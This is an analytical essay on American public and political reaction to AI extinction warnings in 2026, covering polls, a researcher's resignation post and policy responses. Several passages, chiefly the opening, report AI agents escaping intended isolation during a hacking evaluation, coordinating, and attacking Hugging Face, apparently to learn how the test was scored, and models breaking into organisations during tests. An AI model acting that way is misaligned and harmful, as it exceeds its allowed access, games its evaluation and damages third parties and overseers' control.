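From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

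This was much closer to what Thomas Birkland calls a focusing event than any film or book had been. It was sudden, it harmed a real company, and it suggested that similar systems could do worse. AI systems had just ignored their limits and worked together, so nobody had to imagine it. But nobody died, and most people had never heard of the company, so the harm was less visible than an oil spill.

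The first important response came from OpenAI, which announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. No film or open letter in this history had led to a comparable response within five weeks. But OpenAI had a direct interest in containing the problem and did not need a surge of public concern to act.

AI company employees published an open letter on 28 July, eight days after OpenAI traced the attack. Two days after the letter, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. As with GPT-4 and the pause letter, these events came too close together for anyone to separate their effects on attention. The first wave of interest began before the employees' letter, which can hardly have caused it but may have prolonged it.

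The attack also brought *The AI Doc* back into the news. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an October interview with Roher and Harris, introduced the film by noting that AI-driven hacks since its release had further alarmed people who study the subject. Roher said he was "really scared". There is no comparable evidence that the film had prepared the public for the attack.

### Whether extinction messages mobilise people

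In November 2025, between the superintelligence statement and the film, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that campaigners should stop leading with extinction if they wanted the public to act. They do not dismiss the danger, and say early warnings moved them to act, but they think most of the public is unlike them.

They give three psychological reasons. People avoid or reject messages that remind them of death, so a title like Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch readers' attention and then put them off. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. Finally, people engage more readily with things that relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The evidence for these reasons comes mostly from studies of other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising, so it makes the argument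 plausible but doesn't test it.

The direct test was a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, which ended the day before the superintelligence statement came out. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. In its simplest form, the score for a message is:

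score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the survey. A hypothetical message picked as the most compelling 700 times and as the least compelling 1,050 times would score −0.1. Jobs ranked first among the themes, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

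This method stops people from calling everything important, but the scores are relative. Existential risk can come last even if its messages moved many people, as long as the other messages moved more people. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction. A single badly received line about a chatbot therapist lowered the score of the whole mental-health theme, and something similar could have happened to existential risk.

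More importantly, nobody in the survey had to take any action. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore do best in the comparison without getting anyone to attend a meeting.

Events in the following months support part of the argument. The book sold well, the statement collected signatures and critics praised the film, but none led to a documented change in policy. Meanwhile, worry about jobs rose, most of all among the young, and complaints about data centres reached members of Congress from both parties. But *The AI Doc* is a poor test of extinction messages, because it covered nearly every danger on the team's list and still sold only about 106,000 tickets. Its small audience may be due more to its being a documentary than to its discussion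 of extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues also measured the average response among the public, but a campaign does not always need to persuade the average person. ControlAI needed a few members of the House of Lords, and the superintelligence statement brought together people as far apart politically as Bannon and Rice. A message that most people reject could still recruit the few who write letters, fund campaigns or leave jobs at AI companies, and the survey was not designed to identify them.

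The attack on Hugging Face does not fit the team's division between abstract and concrete dangers. It was a recent event with a named victim, which by the team's account should hold people's interest, but it was alarming because AI agents had escaped their operators' control. Before July 2026 campaigners usually had to choose between talking about a harm people could see and a danger that might kill everyone, but after the attack they could use a visible harm to explain the larger danger.

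## A researcher's resignation post and what followed, September to December 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of text. In a seven-post thread, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that some who tried to sound sensible in the press admitted in private that they were afraid.

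He also explained why people who believed this kept going. In his account, many at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they thought they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down together, because he thought July's attack on Hugging Face had made such agreements more realistic. He thought preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities.

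Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and had not resigned, replied within hours. By the next morning, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, had reported that Hubinger called Coxon correct. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the odds of this within ten years at over 10 per cent, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) adds that his estimate assumed no stronger regulation and no coordinated slowdown, a condition many reports left out. On the same assumption, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent.

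### How far the posts travelled

The thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) by the technology blogger paddo. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, described the posts as "seen by 100 million people", but one person who scrolls past a post three times can add three views. Because of these repeat views, and because X has users all over the world, the view count can't be converted into a share of Americans.

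Most of the views came very early. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported 142 million views in an article about the "past 36 hours", or about 95 million a day. The count took roughly three more days to reach 169 million, at about 9 million a day. The times are approximate and the two counts may not cover exactly the same posts, but daily new views had evidently fallen by about nine-tenths within the week. By then people were hearing about Coxon from television and newspapers, so interest in the subject may not have fallen as fast as interest in the thread.

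A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September is a better guide to the general public's attention. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and the question was about the companies' calls rather than Coxon's post. Even so, far more people followed this news than saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas that spring.

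Some of what people heard was slightly wrong. Coxon had said that insiders feared extinction by the end of the decade, or about 2030. Hubinger had given odds for the next ten years, to 2036. But paddo's summary gave Hubinger's estimate as over 10 per cent "this decade", a shorter period that makes the same number considerably more alarming.

### Why this warning spread

Little in the thread was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements about safety since 2023, most of them by more senior people. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. The closest comparison is Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". His post had about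 a million views after 48 hours. Coxon left the same company seven months later with a similar message and drew over a hundred times as many views.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against the AI industry for other reasons. Several pollsters found that opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, as Sharma was leaving. By September, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction. There was no such backlash in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google and gave his warning.

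This is plausible, but someone angry about an electricity bill has no reason to believe that AI could cause human extinction. Opposition to data centres also only doubled, perhaps, between the two resignations at Anthropic, while the number of views rose a hundredfold, so something must have multiplied the effect.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) attributed the reaction instead to events in AI itself. People had tried to raise alarm about AI risk for years with little effect, he wrote, but the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's claimed breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, had persuaded outsiders that they should perhaps pay attention. He added that fear is the simplest story to tell. On this account, Sharma's warning failed because it came before the attack. In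 September, readers who doubted that AI could escape human control had a recent example to consider, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by its own models the same week.

Hubinger's reply also set this case apart from those of Leike and Sharma, who were leaving and whom the public could suppose had fallen out with their employers. Hubinger was still in charge of the relevant research when he agreed with Coxon and gave a number. Two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Because Hubinger replied so soon after the first post, nobody can say how widely it would have spread without him.

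The launch was also partly organised. According to Lambert, Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s main author, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to share the thread, but he offers no proof and considers such requests normal. He thinks nobody involved expected the result. Press arrangements do not distinguish this resignation from earlier ones, since Hinton had explained his departure to the *New York Times*.

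Chance may explain much of the remaining difference in views. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, so more of them repeat it and others hear it more often. A small early advantage, such as a well-timed share from the right account, can grow into an enormous one. That would account for a hundredfold difference between two similar posts without an equally large change in the public. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence for or against Coxon's claim.

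Apart from explanations that favor the explainer's own side, the attack on Hugging Face and Hubinger's reply fit the timing best, since nothing similar accompanied Leike's or Sharma's resignation. Because only one resignation post succeeded, nobody can tell whether the attack or the reply was necessary.

### Whether the industry imposed the story

The science writer Philip Ball objected to the whole debate in a *Prospect* magazine article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argued that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else by drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and encouraging the belief that a few exceptional men are building something the rest of us cannot understand. Journalists, he argued, then treat those men as the natural authorities on the danger. His example was the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, when Hinton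 called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god."

There is poor evidence for a cruder version of this charge, that the warnings were advertising. Axios noted that Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, and that some people took Hubinger's post for calculated fear marketing. But Coxon left two months before he was due to receive his shares, and he suggested a temporary ban that would hurt both companies. Telling investors that a company has no plan for controlling its main product is also unlikely to attract them. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26 per cent thought the warnings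 were marketing.

Ball thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth, so his argument does not depend on the crude version. He is right that most people quoted in the first days worked, or had worked, for AI companies. Knowing how to build a system does not make someone good at estimating the odds of an unprecedented catastrophe, and Lambert, who works in the field, thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. But Ball's argument explains why interviewers deferred to Hinton better than it explains the sudden response in September 2026. As he points out, the industry had been telling this story for years, and the best reason he offers for the timing is that Coxon may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about AI.

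In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so it is also hard to call the public deferential. Some of these distrustful Americans may have believed Coxon because he had turned against those leaders.

### From 33 to 73 per cent

Pollsters produced very different estimates of how many Americans feared for humanity. Quinnipiac's headline figure was 73 per cent, while a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos put it at 33 per cent, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Other pollsters asked about related worries. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) covered AI models acting on their own, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between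 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

| Poll | Date, 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
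| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults, online | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried they have not |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | September, published 8 October | Adults nationwide | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |
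| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Published in October | Adults on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Only three of these questions concern the survival of humanity, and their headline figures differ mostly because they include different answers. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent combines the 38 per cent who were very concerned with the 35 per cent who were somewhat concerned. Politico's 63 per cent combines the 17 per cent who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, the 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and the 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. ABC's 33 per cent includes only people who chose "high risk". Counting only the stronger answers in each poll gives 38, 37 and 33 per cent. Despite their different questions and samples, the three polls therefore agree fairly closely that somewhat more than a third of Americans took the danger very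 seriously.

The wording probably accounts for some of the rest. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, and people can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility without believing that the risk of extinction is high. Headlines blurred the difference further. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* described Politico's result as fear, although respondents had rated the size of a risk, not how they felt about it.

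People can believe in a danger without worrying much about it. Lakshya Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June, three months before Coxon's post. Twenty-seven per cent of respondents thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of the full sample named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of those issues.

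Extinction also ranked below four other risks in the ABC poll: 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent of it eliminating many jobs, 62 per cent of people losing the ability to make decisions without it, and 54 per cent of greater inequality. Although Coxon and Hubinger had drawn attention to AI that nobody controls, when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so by themselves. CBS found the same order.

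People still drew on old films to picture the danger from AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving lorries. He then brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people related to it.

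### Whether concern rose after the post

In June, 27 per cent of voters expected extinction, and in October, 33 per cent of adults saw a high risk of it. The questions and samples differed, so the six-point gap is not evidence that concern rose or that Coxon had any effect on it.

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in the poll that ended on 20 September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If August's was about the same, the margin for the difference is just over four points, so the rise could easily be chance. In Quinnipiac's poll of 30 September, 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters described as little changed since March. Neither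 question mentions extinction, however, and someone might become more afraid of superintelligence without changing their mind about AI's effect on daily life.

Elsewhere, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives some sign of a rise, based on a survey of 18–21 September. But the attack in July could have caused a quick rise in concern, and a September survey would still have picked it up. Isolating the effect of Coxon's post would take two surveys with the same question, one completed just before 8 September and the other soon after.

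YouGov's question about AI ending the human race, which it has asked since April 2023, comes closest to measuring fear of extinction over time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares two readings taken three years apart. Concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent by about September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

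Most of the liberals' rise probably came before Coxon resigned. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that the proportion of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent in June 2026. Pew asked a different question from YouGov, but its 18-point rise is close to YouGov's 19, and it finished its survey more than two months before the post.

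### Trump's remarks and the parties

President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", and by 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that slowing down would give China an advantage. When a president takes such a clear position, one would expect his supporters to move towards it and his opponents away from it.

Opinion in September and October was certainly divided by party, but it had been dividing for some time.

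| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | July–August 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| Same question (Pew) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Same question (Pew) | June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | March 2026 | 46% | 37% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 13–15 September 2026 | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
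| AI's risks are very serious (Economist/YouGov) | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | October 2026 | 40% | 24% |

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats by 13 points in 2023, but by June 2026 Democrats led by seven. Pew attributes the change mainly to growing concern among liberal Democrats and a 14-point fall among conservative Republicans. Republicans' concern dropped between 2023 and 2024 and again after Trump returned to office. Perhaps some of them worried less about a technology their own government was promoting, while Democrats came to associate it with Trump and the company heads around him. The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 58 per cent in 2024 to 75 per cent in 2026, while the Republican share hardly changed.

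YouGov had also found by March that Democrats were more concerned about extinction, so Trump's September remarks cannot have created the division, though they may have widened it. The gaps of 24 and 16 points in the last two rows are larger than any measured before the post, but pollsters had not asked those questions earlier, and the figures count only the strongest answers. On Politico's looser measure, the gap was ten points.

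Many of Trump's voters disagreed with him. Sixty per cent of them saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and 44 per cent wanted a pause in development, compared with 58 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters. The parties differed on AI, but much less than they do on most subjects that Trump has called a hoax. About half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the same survey, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, though few thought either party had an advantage on the subject. CBS News concluded from its poll that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about everything else.

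### What officials did

Politicians responded within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Don Beyer, also a Democrat, hoped such warnings would help his colleagues see the need for swift regulation. Most surprisingly, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had been among the loudest advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing models people cannot control.

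Much of the activity that followed had begun before 8 September:

- Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres when Coxon resigned, according to Axios.
- Representative Ted Lieu called for a "kill switch" for AI, but this renewed an earlier push.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September, but the inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.
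- California's legislature had to finish passing bills by 31 August, so any AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September had got through both chambers before the post.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI about the July attack in the same week as the resignation. The attack would have justified an inquiry even if Coxon had not resigned.

It is harder to tell whether the post led to Sanders's meetings. Within two days of the post, Axios reported that he would brief senators the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers". On 15 September he and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington. Organisers rarely assemble politicians, researchers and industry insiders in seven days, so planning had probably started before the post. The post must have helped to draw attendees. Sanders told the audience that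 Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties.

The clearest candidates for new action came from the companies and the White House. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But the open letter in July had already asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Coxon probably had more effect on when Amodei published and how many people read the essay than on what Amodei thought.

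On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump described it as a "constitution" under which they would police themselves. Nothing suggests that the accord was in preparation before the post. But Coxon's resignation was one cause among several, because by late September the White House was also dealing with the July attack, further incidents at OpenAI, and company heads who were asking to slow down. The accord was voluntary and much weaker than the public wanted. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

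Congress passed nothing in the first weeks, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. In John Kingdon's terms, there was now a recognised problem and there were proposals, including Sanders's ban, but the White House and the leaders of the Republican majority lacked the political will to act. Cruz had notably changed his tone, calling the risk frightening, but he had not yet voted for any measure to address it.

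### The midterm elections

Americans voted on 3 November, eight weeks after the post. The economy and the state of democracy were the leading issues in the national exit poll by CBS News (2026). A week after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan described another survey at a *Newsweek* event. Adam Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes him as saying that AI was "the bottom option at one percent" among the things that had decided people's votes.

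That figure measures AI's importance relative to other issues, so it is compatible with the 73 per cent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned. Nor does it show that interest had collapsed since September, because AI ranked low both before and after the post. In June, only 6 per cent of voters put it among their top two issues, and more people will name an issue when they can choose two than when they are asked what decided their vote.

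Data centres mattered more. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities opposed building them in their own communities, and that more than half of voters considered the subject a major factor, though not the most important one. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. The results were still striking, but the measures concerned land, water and electricity, and the campaign against data centres had been winning for months before Coxon became known.

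Fear of losing control may still have played a part. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said the voters he met felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control" and were not angry about any one thing AI had done. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought public warnings from AI executives about jobs and other risks had added to an older distrust of technology companies. Neither had figures to show how many voters felt this way or whether they were thinking about extinction.

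Buchanan spoke on 10 November, nine weeks after Coxon's first post. That is enough time to see that the thread quickly stopped gaining views and that AI did not decide the election, but not to see whether concern about extinction will last. After the pause letter of 2023, the decline in YouGov's figure took nearly a year to become clear. A similar decline from September 2026 would not be visible in polls until the spring or summer of 2027.
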